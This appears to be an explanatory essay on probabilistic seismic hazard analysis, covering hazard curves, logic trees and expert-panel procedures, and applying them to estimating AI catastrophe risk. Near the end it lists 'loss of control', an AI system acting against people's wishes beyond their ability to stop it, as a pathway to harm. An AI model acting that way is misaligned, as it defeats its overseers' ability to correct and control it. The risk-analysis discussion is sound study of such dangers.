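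Seismologists now have better evidence for such judgements. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2024) combines earthquake catalogues with measurements of ground deformation and fault slip rates, and with traces of prehistoric earthquakes. The slip rate gives a rough check on how often a fault should break. If the two sides of a fault move past each other by an average of 5 millimetres a year, and each large earthquake shifts them by 2 metres, such earthquakes must come about every 400 years.

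### How many earthquakes of each size

The analyst then estimates how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude. In most regions the numbers follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, named after the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or greater. The constant a reflects how active the region is, and b reflects how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Baker gives a typical b of about 1, so each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region that has one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every year should have one of magnitude 5 or more every ten years, and one of magnitude 7 or more every thousand years.

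The constants vary from place to place. Cornell used a record from Turkey covering 1,953 years, for which a was 5.51 (counting earthquakes over the whole period, not per year) and b was 0.644. These values give about 195 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more and 10 of magnitude 7 or more. With a b of 1, the same 195 earthquakes would have included about two of magnitude 7 or more.

Taken literally, the law gives a small rate even to a magnitude 11 earthquake. Magnitude depends on the area of fault that breaks, and no fault is big enough to produce an earthquake that large. Analysts therefore usually set a maximum magnitude for each source and assign a rate of zero above it.

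They also need to estimate how far from the site earthquakes will happen. Suppose the site is in the middle of a circular area 100 kilometres in radius, with earthquakes equally likely everywhere in it. Only 1% of them will start within 10 kilometres of the site, because a circle of that radius covers 1% of the area. The worst-case method would assume an earthquake directly under the building, whereas PSHA weights that location by its small probability.

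### From an earthquake to shaking at the site

A ground-motion model gives the probability of each level of shaking at a site for an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance. Researchers fit these models to thousands of recordings from dozens of earthquakes. One common measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration, A, in units of g, the acceleration of a falling object. Modern models have dozens of coefficients, so Baker teaches the method with an obsolete but simple one from 1979:

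average of ln A = −0.152 + 0.859M − 1.803 ln(R + 25)

R is the distance in kilometres. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 kilometres away, the formula gives a median of 0.376 g, so half of such earthquakes will shake the site harder than that.

The model also has to describe the large scatter around the median. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 kilometres from the fault recorded values from 0.15 g to more than 1 g on one measure of shaking. Magnitude and distance only crudely summarise how a fault breaks and how waves travel through uneven rock, so two earthquakes with the same magnitude and distance can produce very different shaking. Researchers usually assume that the logarithm of the shaking follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In Baker's simple model, the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.57. The magnitude 6.5 earthquake then has a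 4.3% chance of producing shaking above 1 g at 10 kilometres and a 0.08% chance at 30 kilometres.

Cornell's 1968 formula had no such scatter. According to *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion* (Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson, 2004), scatter entered ordinary practice with the first widely available PSHA computer program, which McGuire published in 1976. Suppose the only fault near a site produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake once a century, always 10 kilometres away. Without scatter, each earthquake produces 0.376 g at the site, so the shaking never reaches 1 g. With scatter, each earthquake has a 0.043 chance of exceeding 1 g, so the yearly rate is 0.01 × 0.043, or about once in 2,300 years.

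### Adding up the rates

The PSHA equation combines all these parts:

rate(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(shaking exceeds x | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dm dr

Here νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes from source i above some minimum magnitude, usually about 5, below which analysts expect no damage. fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) describe how those earthquakes are spread over magnitudes and distances. The double integral is the chance that a single earthquake from that source, of unknown size and location, will shake the site harder than x. Multiplying by νᵢ turns this chance into a yearly rate, and the analyst adds the rates for all the sources. Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Quantitative Seismic Risk Analysis*, gives her late husband's "cocktail-napkin" description of his original model, which summed over the length of each fault and then over all the faults.

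The calculation fits in a small table for an invented site with one source at a fixed distance. The source produces ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per century, and b is 1. The engineer wants to know how often the shaking will exceed 0.3 g.

| Magnitude | Earthquakes a year | Chance that each exceeds 0.3 g | Times a year above 0.3 g | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 | 32% |
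| 6 to 7 | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.00135 | 47% |
| Over 7 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.00060 | 21% |
| Total | 0.1 | | 0.00285 | 100% |

The total of 0.00285 a year means that shaking at the site will exceed 0.3 g once every 351 years on average. There is a 75% chance that a century of records from the site includes no such shaking, but the engineer still has a rate for it. Repeating the calculation for 0.1 g, 0.2 g, 0.4 g and so on gives the whole hazard curve.

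### What "10% in 50 years" means

Engineers usually want the probability that the shaking will exceed some level during a building's life, not a yearly rate. If earthquakes come at random, at a constant average rate and without regard to when the last one happened, they form what statisticians call a Poisson process. The probability of at least one exceedance in t years is then:

P = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

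At the invented site, the expected number of exceedances in 50 years (rate × t) is 0.00285 × 50 = 0.1425, and P, the probability of at least one, is 13.3%. The probability is slightly lower than the expected number because some 50-year periods will have two or more exceedances.

Many hazard maps show the shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. To find the matching rate, an analyst sets P to 0.1 and t to 50, which gives −ln(0.9)/50, or 0.00211 a year. Seismologists call the reciprocal of this rate, about 475 years, the return period. A 2% chance in 50 years corresponds to a return period of about 2,475 years.

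A return period is the average time between exceedances, and the actual gaps vary. For shaking with a 475-year return period, the chance of at least one exceedance in any 475 years is 63%, so more than a third of such periods will have none. Under the Poisson assumption, a town that felt such shaking last year is as likely to feel it this year as it was before.

The 10% figure is a convention. PSHA estimates how likely each level of shaking is, but people have to decide how much danger to accept. According to USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?*, 10% gave values close to those that engineers in California were already using in the 1970s. In the eastern United States, it gave values too low for the designs then being considered, and something nearer 5% in 50 years was more useful.

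### Which earthquakes matter most

The last column of the table shows which earthquakes contribute most to the hazard. Magnitude 5 to 6 earthquakes are ten times as common as magnitude 6 to 7 earthquakes, but only one in a hundred produces shaking above 0.3 g at the site. Most earthquakes above magnitude 7 do, but they occur once in a thousand years. Magnitude 6 to 7 earthquakes contribute nearly half the total because they are both fairly common and fairly strong. Dividing the total this way is called disaggregation.

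Each fault's share of the hazard changes with the level of shaking. In Baker's example, one fault produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 kilometres from the site once a century, and another produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake 20 kilometres away once in 500 years. The first fault contributes 77% of the rate of shaking above 0.376 g, but only 58% of the rate above 1 g. Beyond about 1.5 g, the second fault contributes more. An engineer who needed the dam to survive extreme shaking would therefore plan for the wrong earthquake if she considered only the most common cause of moderate shaking.

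Disaggregation also helps a critic see which inputs matter. At the invented site, doubling the rate of earthquakes over magnitude 7 would raise the total by 21%, while doubling the rate of magnitude 6 to 7 earthquakes would raise it by 47%. Which inputs are most worth checking for errors depends on the level of shaking.

### Why the extrapolation can work

A century of records at the invented site would probably contain no earthquake over magnitude 7, but it should contain about ten of magnitude 5 or more. If the Gutenberg-Richter law holds for smaller earthquakes too, the records should also contain about a hundred of magnitude 4 or more and a thousand of magnitude 3 or more. Seismologists can use these small earthquakes to estimate the rate of the large ones.

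That only works if the scaling law is stable, and a small error in b causes a large error in the estimated rate of large earthquakes. An estimate of b from a hundred earthquakes typically has a standard error of about 0.1. If a region has one magnitude 4 earthquake a year, a b of 1.0 implies one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every thousand years, while a b of 0.9 implies one every 500 years. A hundred small earthquakes are enough to estimate the rate of small earthquakes to within about 10%, but they leave the rate of large ones uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

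The catalogue also has to be reasonably complete. Older instruments missed many small earthquakes, which makes the past look quieter than it was. Petersen and colleagues think the number of recorded earthquakes in Alaska has risen over time probably because people installed more seismographs. Written records can extend a catalogue much further back, but mostly for earthquakes large enough that people wrote about them. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment of Palghar District, Maharashtra, India* (2026) uses 714 earthquakes going back to 1594, and there were no instruments for most of that period.

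Seismologists can use shaking recorded in one place to estimate shaking in another because seismic waves weaken with distance in a fairly regular way and soft soil usually strengthens them. For a site that has never felt a magnitude 7 earthquake, they can use records from places that have, provided that the rock and faults are similar enough. Nobody has observed the exact event of interest, but seismologists have observed each step leading to it, or something close to it.

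Seismic hazard analysis also requires the process that causes earthquakes to change slowly. The forces that load faults hardly change over a few centuries, so past rates are a reasonable guide to the next 50 years. But people can quickly change the rate of the earthquakes they cause. Companies in the central United States set off thousands of earthquakes by injecting waste water underground. The number peaked around 2015 and fell after better management. Petersen and colleagues therefore leave these earthquakes out of the national model. The USGS instead made separate one-year forecasts for them, the last in 2018.

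Even for natural earthquakes, the extrapolation has a limit. Petersen and colleagues consider their model best defined for return periods between about 475 and 10,000 years. For rarer shaking, the prehistoric evidence is too hard to interpret unless geologists study the particular faults in detail, as they do for nuclear plants and important dams.

### Do earthquakes really come at random?

Cornell knew that the Poisson assumption was physically doubtful, because aftershocks cluster and steadily building strain should make a long-quiet fault more likely to break. He kept it because the data on large earthquakes did not clearly contradict it and many regions had too little data to estimate anything beyond an average rate. The failed Parkfield prediction used a more elaborate model fitted to only six earthquake dates.

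The assumption often makes little difference to the result. Baker reports that a 1988 study by Cornell and Winterstein found it accurate unless three conditions hold together: a single source dominates the hazard, that source breaks at regular intervals, and more than the average interval has passed since it last broke. A site beside the Parkfield fault in the early 1990s might have met all three conditions, if the earthquakes there had been regular.

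The treatment of aftershocks is more controversial. Analysts have traditionally removed aftershocks and foreshocks from the catalogue so that it contains only independent earthquakes, a step called declustering. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201 Technical QA* defends this on the grounds that aftershocks occur only for a short period after a main shock and have usually caused a small part of the damage in the United States. But it acknowledges the objection that people must repair the damage whatever seismologists call the earthquake.

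Field, Milner and Luco (2022), in *The seismic hazard implications of declustering and poisson assumptions*, conclude that it is better to keep aftershocks and treat them as independent than to remove them by declustering. Field, Milner and Porter (2025), in *Risk implications of Poisson assumptions and declustering*, argue that declustering is not scientifically justifiable. They also compared the Poisson model, which treats earthquakes as independent, with one that includes how earthquakes trigger each other. When they added up all the losses in each period, the Poisson model gave a higher risk of intermediate losses and a lower risk of the largest ones, because it left out large triggered earthquakes that add to the total. It therefore understates the risk that matters most to anyone mainly worried about extreme losses. The 2023 national model already takes its overall earthquake rates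 from the full catalogue and uses the declustered catalogues only to estimate where earthquakes are likely to happen.

### How large can an earthquake be?

Analysts can rarely observe a source's maximum magnitude, because the largest earthquake it can produce may not have happened since records began. Cornell warned that there were too few data on the largest magnitudes to support any assumption about their frequency with confidence. Some faults may also repeatedly produce large earthquakes of about the same size, more often than the Gutenberg-Richter law implies.

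The choice has a moderate effect at the invented site. If the source cannot produce earthquakes over magnitude 7, the chance of exceeding 0.3 g in 50 years falls from 13.3% to 10.6%. If earthquakes over magnitude 7 are three times as common as the law implies, the chance rises to 18.3%. The choice would matter far more for much stronger shaking, which mostly comes from the largest earthquakes. Analysts usually try several values and give each a weight in a logic tree.

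### Can the ground shake without limit?

The bell curve that describes the scatter has no upper end, so a standard ground-motion model gives some probability to any level of shaking, however extreme. This matters little at ordinary return periods. Strasser and colleagues show an example in which analysts cut off the curve at either three or six standard deviations above the average. The two choices gave almost the same hazard at a rate of one in 10,000 a year, but at one in ten million, the hazard depended largely on the cut-off.

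That became a practical problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site of a planned nuclear waste store, where analysts had to consider rates as low as one in 100 million a year. They set no upper limit on the strength of the shaking. When they scaled up real recordings to match the calculated hazard, some of the ground motions for a rate of one in ten million a year reached 20 g. Strasser and colleagues consider the study's extreme values probably unphysical, because rock and soil can transmit only so much force before they fail.

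Setting a limit on shaking is difficult too. An early proposal, influenced by a 1940 recording from El Centro, California, put the maximum ground acceleration at 0.5 g. Later researchers proposed higher limits as instruments recorded stronger shaking. Strasser and colleagues argue that a limit should come from the physics of how strongly the ground can shake. The strongest shaking recorded so far may only reflect how few instruments have been close to large earthquakes.

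Other critics object to how analysts measure the scatter. Analysts pool recordings from many places and earthquakes, then assume that shaking at a single site will vary just as much from one earthquake to the next. Wang and Zhou (2007), in their *Comment* on an article by Bommer and Abrahamson, argue that this confuses variation between places with variation over time. They have a point, because if the soil at one site strengthens the waves in every earthquake, more recordings there would reveal the effect. Treating it as chance mistakes epistemic uncertainty for aleatory variability.

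Wang and Zhou also argue that the PSHA equation is invalid because the scatter depends on magnitude and distance. This is less convincing, because the equation uses a separate probability for each magnitude and distance, so the scatter can differ between them. In their *Reply*, Bommer and Abrahamson (2007) said that the comment was a fundamental objection to PSHA and did not directly address their article. They had argued there that modern hazard estimates are often higher than older ones mainly because the older studies ignored the scatter or artificially reduced its effect.

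## How does seismic hazard analysis represent disagreement and ignorance?

Seismologists often disagree about the inputs to a hazard calculation, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce or which ground-motion model suits the local rock. Analysts therefore repeat the calculation for every combination of inputs they consider defensible, give each combination a weight, and keep all the results. Readers can then see how much the hazard curve depends on the choice of inputs, which a single curve based on the best-supported values would not show.

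### Logic trees

A logic tree is a diagram of these choices. It forks at each uncertain input, with one weighted branch for each alternative, and the weights at each fork add up to 1. Each path from the trunk to a tip is one complete model of the hazard, and its weight is the product of the branch weights along that path.

At the invented site, shaking exceeded 0.3 g at a rate of 0.00285 a year. Suppose the experts disagree about how often the source produces earthquakes over magnitude 7. They give a weight of 0.3 to the view that it cannot produce any, 0.5 to the rate implied by the Gutenberg-Richter law, and 0.2 to three times that rate. They also give a weight of 0.6 to the original ground-motion model and 0.4 to another that makes shaking above 0.3 g half as likely.

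| Earthquakes over magnitude 7 | Original ground-motion model (0.6) | Weaker ground-motion model (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.3) | 0.00225 a year, weight 0.18 | 0.00113 a year, weight 0.12 |
| Gutenberg-Richter rate (0.5) | 0.00285 a year, weight 0.30 | 0.00143 a year, weight 0.20 |
| Three times that rate (0.2) | 0.00405 a year, weight 0.12 | 0.00203 a year, weight 0.08 |

The six answers range from once in 247 years to once in 889 years, and their weighted mean is about once in 430 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives six hazard curves. Each curve describes the aleatory variability within one model, and the spread between the curves shows the epistemic uncertainty.

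Real families are much larger. *Uncertainties in natural systems may be uncomfortable, but ignoring them would be absurd* (2026), by Marzocchi, Montanari and an Italian task force, shows one for L'Aquila, built from 11 earthquake models with various parameters. It also gives a simpler example from the Kamp, an Austrian river. Four standard statistical curves, fitted to the same 71 years of flood peaks, give different estimates for a flood that comes once in 500 years. The record is too short to show which curve is right about floods that rare.

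The weights usually come from judgement, because there are too few large earthquakes to calculate them from data. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* (MacGillivray, 2020) describes how scientists set them for California's official earthquake forecast. In one version, they gave branches equal weight unless they saw clear evidence for one of them. In the next, they set some weights by informally polling workshop participants. Critics of an early version objected that its scientists had favoured the models with the most data, and that the amount of data about a model has no bearing on whether it is true.

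Scientists also disagree about what a branch's weight means. If it is the probability that the branch is true, the branches have to cover every possibility. The second California forecast left out some important processes, such as ruptures that jump from one fault to another, because nobody understood them well enough. Many analysts now treat the weight as their confidence that a branch is the best model available. This interpretation is easier to defend, but it makes the average harder to interpret, because a weighted mean is the probability of the shaking only if each weight is the probability that its branch is right. MacGillivray concludes that the spread of a logic tree is a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

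### Mean and median

Suppose three models put the yearly probability of some severe shaking at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and experts weight them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is:

0.4 × 0.00001 + 0.4 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002044

The mean is about 1 in 490. The median is 1 in 10,000, the estimate at which the accumulated weight, counting up from the lowest estimate, passes one half. The mean is about twenty times the median because 98% of it comes from the branch to which the experts give the least weight.

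If the experts halve the weight on the 1 in 100 estimate and give the other half to the other two branches, the mean nearly halves and the median doesn't change. If they decide that the most optimistic model should have given zero, the mean falls by only 0.2%. Anyone who disputes the mean should therefore examine the 1 in 100 estimate and its weight.

For a decision about the coming year, someone who believes the weights should use the mean. A dam owner who used the median would be ignoring a one in five chance that her site is a hundred times more dangerous than the median implies. But she should not treat the mean as a known rate. A known rate of 0.002044 a year would give an 18.5% chance of at least one such event in a century, while calculating the chance for each branch and then taking the weighted average gives 13.1%. The second figure is lower because the danger is concentrated in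 one branch, where a century would often include more than one event, and the extra events raise the mean rate but not the chance of at least one.

The same arithmetic applies to averages of AI forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The average is 10.06%, almost all of it from the concerned group's figure, and it would fall only to 10% if the sceptics said zero. Medians have the opposite fault, because they don't reflect how high the highest forecasts are. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% or more for extinction by 2100, and the median of 3% would have been the same if that whole quarter had said 90%.

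Anyone who averages AI forecasts also needs a reason for the weights. Surveys usually count each person equally, so a view's weight depends on how many people who hold it accepted the invitation and finished the survey. The forecasts must also refer to the same event. Hubinger's and Amodei's refer to different events, so their average would not be the probability of any event.

### Choosing the branches

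In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each published a large study of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States, where many nuclear plants stand. At most sites, the studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly, but their medians were much closer. The institute, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better procedure. Cornell was one of its seven members.

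The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that such studies differed mainly because each team had gathered and combined expert opinion differently. There was often confusion about what the experts were there to do, so the committee separated their roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, often her own. An evaluator examines all the models in the field, including those she dislikes. An integrator then represents the views of the informed technical community in a set of weighted alternatives. One person may play several roles, but must know which one she is playing.

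The committee wanted to know the range of views that a competent scientist could defend and how much credibility each deserved. It didn't ask experts to agree, since it thought they were unlikely to reach a consensus on a complex question in earth science and that no single interpretation was correct. The sponsors also warned against rigidly giving every expert equal weight, because one outlier could then determine the final hazard estimate.

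The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes four levels of study. All have the same aim, but the higher levels involve more people and argument, cost more, and give regulators more assurance. An analyst might use Level 1 to check whether an older study needs updating. For a new study of a critical nuclear site, the NRC wants Level 3 or 4. American nuclear operators reassessed their sites at Level 3 after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

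A Level 3 study has three main workshops. At the first, a small team and outside specialists identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, proponents defend rival models against challenges. The team then builds a draft logic tree and calculates which branches affect the hazard most. At the third workshop, the team defends the draft in front of a panel of independent reviewers. In a Level 4 study, a facilitator works with a formal panel of experts, each of whom makes a separate assessment.

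The reviewers follow the study from the beginning, so they can object while there is still time to change it. The team must give reasons for every branch and weight, and for every published model it leaves out. Its records must be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. The study is complete only when the reviewers sign a letter confirming that the team considered the relevant evidence and represented the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits.

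The NRC tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible, rather than include them at a low weight to seem broad-minded. In the example with three models, removing the 1 in 100 branch and rescaling the other weights cuts the mean to 0.000055, about one thirty-seventh of what it was. Lowering that branch's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 would have a much smaller effect.

The tree may also be too narrow, because people tend to be overconfident and stay close to the first number they hear, and because the published models may not cover all the reasonable possibilities. The NRC advises team leaders to warn experts about such biases and question them about their assumptions. Anyone assessing AI catastrophes should also watch for another bias the NRC lists, the tendency to overrate an event because there is a good story about it.

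A successful review doesn't show that the hazard estimate is right. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the defensible range, so regulators have to rely on the quality of the process. Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015) are blunter in *Bayes and BOGSAT*, describing hazard maps as the work of a "Bunch Of Guys Sitting Around a Table". They don't think seismologists can avoid this at present, but they want mapmakers to publish their assumptions and the spread of results those assumptions produce. They add that a rough map can still be useful, for example to a highway department deciding which bridges to strengthen first.

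An AI panel run this way would differ from the surveys and tournaments so far. In the 2022 tournament, each participant ended by giving a personal probability. SSHAC evaluators would have to identify the models behind those probabilities and decide which ones a specialist could defend. They could not put Hubinger's 10% on the logic tree until someone explained how extinction would happen and why that makes 10% a reasonable figure.

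### A distribution over a frequency

Weighting the branches assigns probabilities to probabilities, and it is not obvious what that means. The seismologists Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan offered an answer in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014), and Marzocchi and Montanari explain and extend that answer.

The analyst first chooses which observations to forecast. For example, she might record a 1 for each year in which shaking at a site exceeds 0.3 g and a 0 for every other year. She then has to judge that the years are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that a long exchangeable sequence has a definite long-run frequency of 1s, even if nobody knows what it is.

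Each model on the logic tree gives an estimate of that frequency. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the estimates, usually a beta distribution, which is flexible and covers quantities between 0 and 1. In this framework, the unknown frequency describes the aleatory variability, and the width of the curve describes the epistemic uncertainty about that frequency. If the true frequency lies outside the curve, the whole set of models is wrong, which is called an ontological error. For example, if the estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a true frequency of 1 in 10 would clearly be an ontological error. Seismologists can test for such errors when they have enough independent observations.

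Marzocchi and Montanari call a forecast complete if it includes both kinds of uncertainty and keeps them separate. A probability of 15% could come from a large body of data, from models that all agree, or from an average of wildly different estimates, and a complete forecast shows which. It also lets engineers choose how cautious to be. For a given probability of exceedance, each hazard curve gives a different strength of shaking, and designers of nuclear plants usually choose a value near the high end instead of the average.

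The spread also determines how much a new event should change a forecast. Suppose two forecasters both expect a large earthquake on a fault every 50 years, or 0.02 a year, and one strikes a year after the last. By a formula in *Bayes and BOGSAT*, a confident forecaster whose estimate has a standard deviation of 0.002 should raise it only to 0.0202, while a less confident one with a standard deviation of 0.02 should raise it to 0.039. Someone who saw only their original forecasts couldn't tell that they should react so differently.

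Exchangeable observations are hard to find for AI. Years are a poor choice because the AI systems of 2036 will differ greatly from those of 2026. The framework lets analysts limit the comparison to cases that share some important condition, so they might group years in which AI systems have similar abilities and safeguards. If they can't define such a group, the spread of expert opinion still shows disagreement, but there is no long-run frequency for the experts to be right or wrong about. Marzocchi and Montanari describe having few or no data as the least desirable situation, in which experts can judge a forecast's reliability only in principle.

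### Stark's objection

The statistician Philip Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, thinks many of these probabilities have no real meaning. He coined the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number and then taking it seriously because it is a number.

His main argument is that a rate isn't necessarily a probability. Suppose you are in a group of 100 people and one of them will die next year. The 1% death rate is your probability of dying only if something like a lottery decides who dies. If a murderer is going to shoot the tallest person, it isn't, because height would decide who dies. Similarly, if one person in the group is called Philip, nobody would say that you have a 1% chance of being Philip.

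If a region has had one magnitude 8 earthquake per century, an analyst may give it a 1% chance of another each year. The analyst has then assumed that a random process produces earthquakes, and Stark sees no basis for that assumption in physics. He compares earthquakes to terrorist bombings, which are unpredictable and more likely in some places than others, but whose timing isn't chosen at random.

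He objects even more strongly to treating ignorance as probability. In his view, combining measured variation with an expert's degree of belief is like treating a guess at an object's weight as equivalent to a reading from a scale. He also rejects the idea that the average and spread of a collection of models give a valid margin of error, because the models are not a random sample of anything. He would rather ask how best to spend a $10 million budget on strengthening a building than how to give it a 90% chance of lasting a century.

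MacGillivray replies that Stark takes too narrow a view of probability, which risk analysts have long used to express degrees of belief. Because a hazard estimate depends on the knowledge that went into it, MacGillivray argues, analysts should tell decision-makers how strong that knowledge is, for instance by saying how much they expect new data to change the estimate. Marzocchi and Jordan reply that pessimists overlook the ability of severe testing to separate what is predictable in a natural system from what is not. A model that treats earthquakes as random can give useful forecasts even though neither reply proves that they are random, but whether it does has to be tested. Stark accepts that standard, but he thinks the earthquake models have failed the tests.

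Stark's objection is stronger against AI forecasts, because there is no past rate of catastrophes to mistake for a probability. The forecast probability is only a degree of belief. Stark accepts that people may reasonably bet on their own beliefs, but asks why anyone else should give those beliefs weight. The best available answer is SSHAC's, that experts should explain their reasons and let opponents attack those reasons.

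His budget question would suit some AI decisions. A government with $100 million for AI safety can compare ways of spending it without agreeing on the probability of extinction. The question would help less in deciding whether $100 million is the right amount, or whether to let a company release a dangerous system, because those decisions require some view of how large the danger is, even if nobody writes it down as a number.

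### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026), Andrew Lohn proposes keeping the numbers but reporting more of them. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

There are three reasonable answers to how likely a star is. One of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four of the six could have stars, and he calls this upper limit of 4/6 Plausibility. One of the three visible sides has a star, so a natural estimate is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due entirely to the hidden sides.

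Lohn writes this as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. They add up to 1, so the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N). He then shows how much a single probability can conceal, using a study in which a concerned group gave a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe and a sceptical group gave 0.1%. These triplets are all consistent with the groups' answers:

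| Possible meaning | Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Concerned, with almost total ignorance | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 25% | 99.85% |
| Sceptical, with much ignorance | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

In the last two rows, the groups see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups really thought this, and nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

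The example depends on his formula for probability, which assumes that the unknown evidence would divide like the known evidence. Someone could just as reasonably split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The probability would then be about 50% for the concerned group in the second row and about 25% for the sceptics, so the 250-fold gap would shrink to a factor of two. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends mostly on how the analyst divides it.

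Combining experts raises the same problem. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders instead represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst handles the conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what remains, which gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. These rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. AI experts have often read the same papers, and for such cases Lohn suggests a different method that works more like an average.

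He acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. Experts also have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability, and may be no better at estimating them than at estimating probabilities.

A decision-maker can still gain from seeing the range. Suppose a star would cost her $60. Her expected loss is then between $10 and $40, depending on the hidden sides. Whatever is on those sides, insurance is worth buying if it costs less than $10 and not worth buying if it costs more than $40. At $25, the decision depends on the hidden sides, so she should consider paying to see another one. If she had been given only a single probability of 1/3, she would have calculated an expected loss of $20 and refused the insurance, without knowing that seeing another side might change her decision.

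But she no longer has a way to choose when she can't investigate further. She must then either weight the possibilities, which brings her back to a logic tree and its mean, or adopt another rule, such as preparing for the worst. Plausibility alone is a poor guide because it is high for any danger that people know little about. Belief alone would lead her to ignore dangers that nobody has studied yet. She also can't grade either number with a proper scoring rule, since neither is meant to be a probability.

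Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and that it won't. They can do that without adopting any of his rules for combining the answers. An expert who says 10% because of a detailed argument and one who says 10% because she has no idea would at least give different answers about the evidence.

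## Can a hazard curve for AI catastrophe be built in the same way?

An analyst could follow every step of a seismic hazard calculation for AI, but she would not have enough data for the most severe events. Cyberattacks that cost millions of dollars are common enough for her to estimate how often larger ones should happen. To estimate how often AI would kill a tenth of humanity, she would have to rely on people's judgment for nearly every number.

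### Matching the parts

Instead of faults, she would list pathways by which AI could cause harm. Three broad ones are misuse, in which people use AI to attack others; loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it; and accidents in critical systems such as power grids and hospitals. The other parts of the calculation also have rough counterparts:

| Seismic hazard analysis | AI counterpart | Data |
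|---|---|---|
| Faults and source areas | Pathways to harm | Records of attacks and misuse; for loss of control, mostly staged tests |
| Earthquakes a year | Attacks, failures or escapes a year | Incomplete counts of the cases people detected |
| Magnitude | Severity if nothing limited the event, in deaths or money | Insurance claims and damage estimates for smaller events |
| Distance and ground | Safeguards, and who or what is exposed | Tests of safeguards, under test conditions |
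| Rate of exceeding each level of shaking | Yearly rate of exceeding each severity | Past losses for small harms, nothing for catastrophes |

Strictly, a curve for AI catastrophe would be a risk curve. A hazard curve would need a scale for the dangerous event itself, such as magnitude for earthquakes, and AI researchers have not agreed on one.

The analyst would then add up the rates for all the pathways, as in the PSHA equation. Suppose she has fairly good estimates for misuse and accidents, but two experts disagree by a factor of 100 about loss of control. With invented numbers, the yearly rates might be:

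| Pathway | Above $1 billion | Above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| Accidents | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Loss of control, low estimate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Loss of control, high estimate | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Total with the low estimate | 0.0501 | 0.0003 |
| Total with the high estimate | 0.06 | 0.00525 |

Disagreement about the pathway with the least data changes the total by only 20% at a billion dollars, but by a factor of more than 17 at a trillion, the scale of event that people worry about most.

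### Models of AI misuse

Researchers have made the most progress in modeling cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To take invented numbers, if 50 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded, and each success did $2 million of damage, the total would be $100 million a year.

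The researchers split an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They estimated the chance of completing each step given success at the one before, then multiplied these chances to get the attack's overall chance of success.

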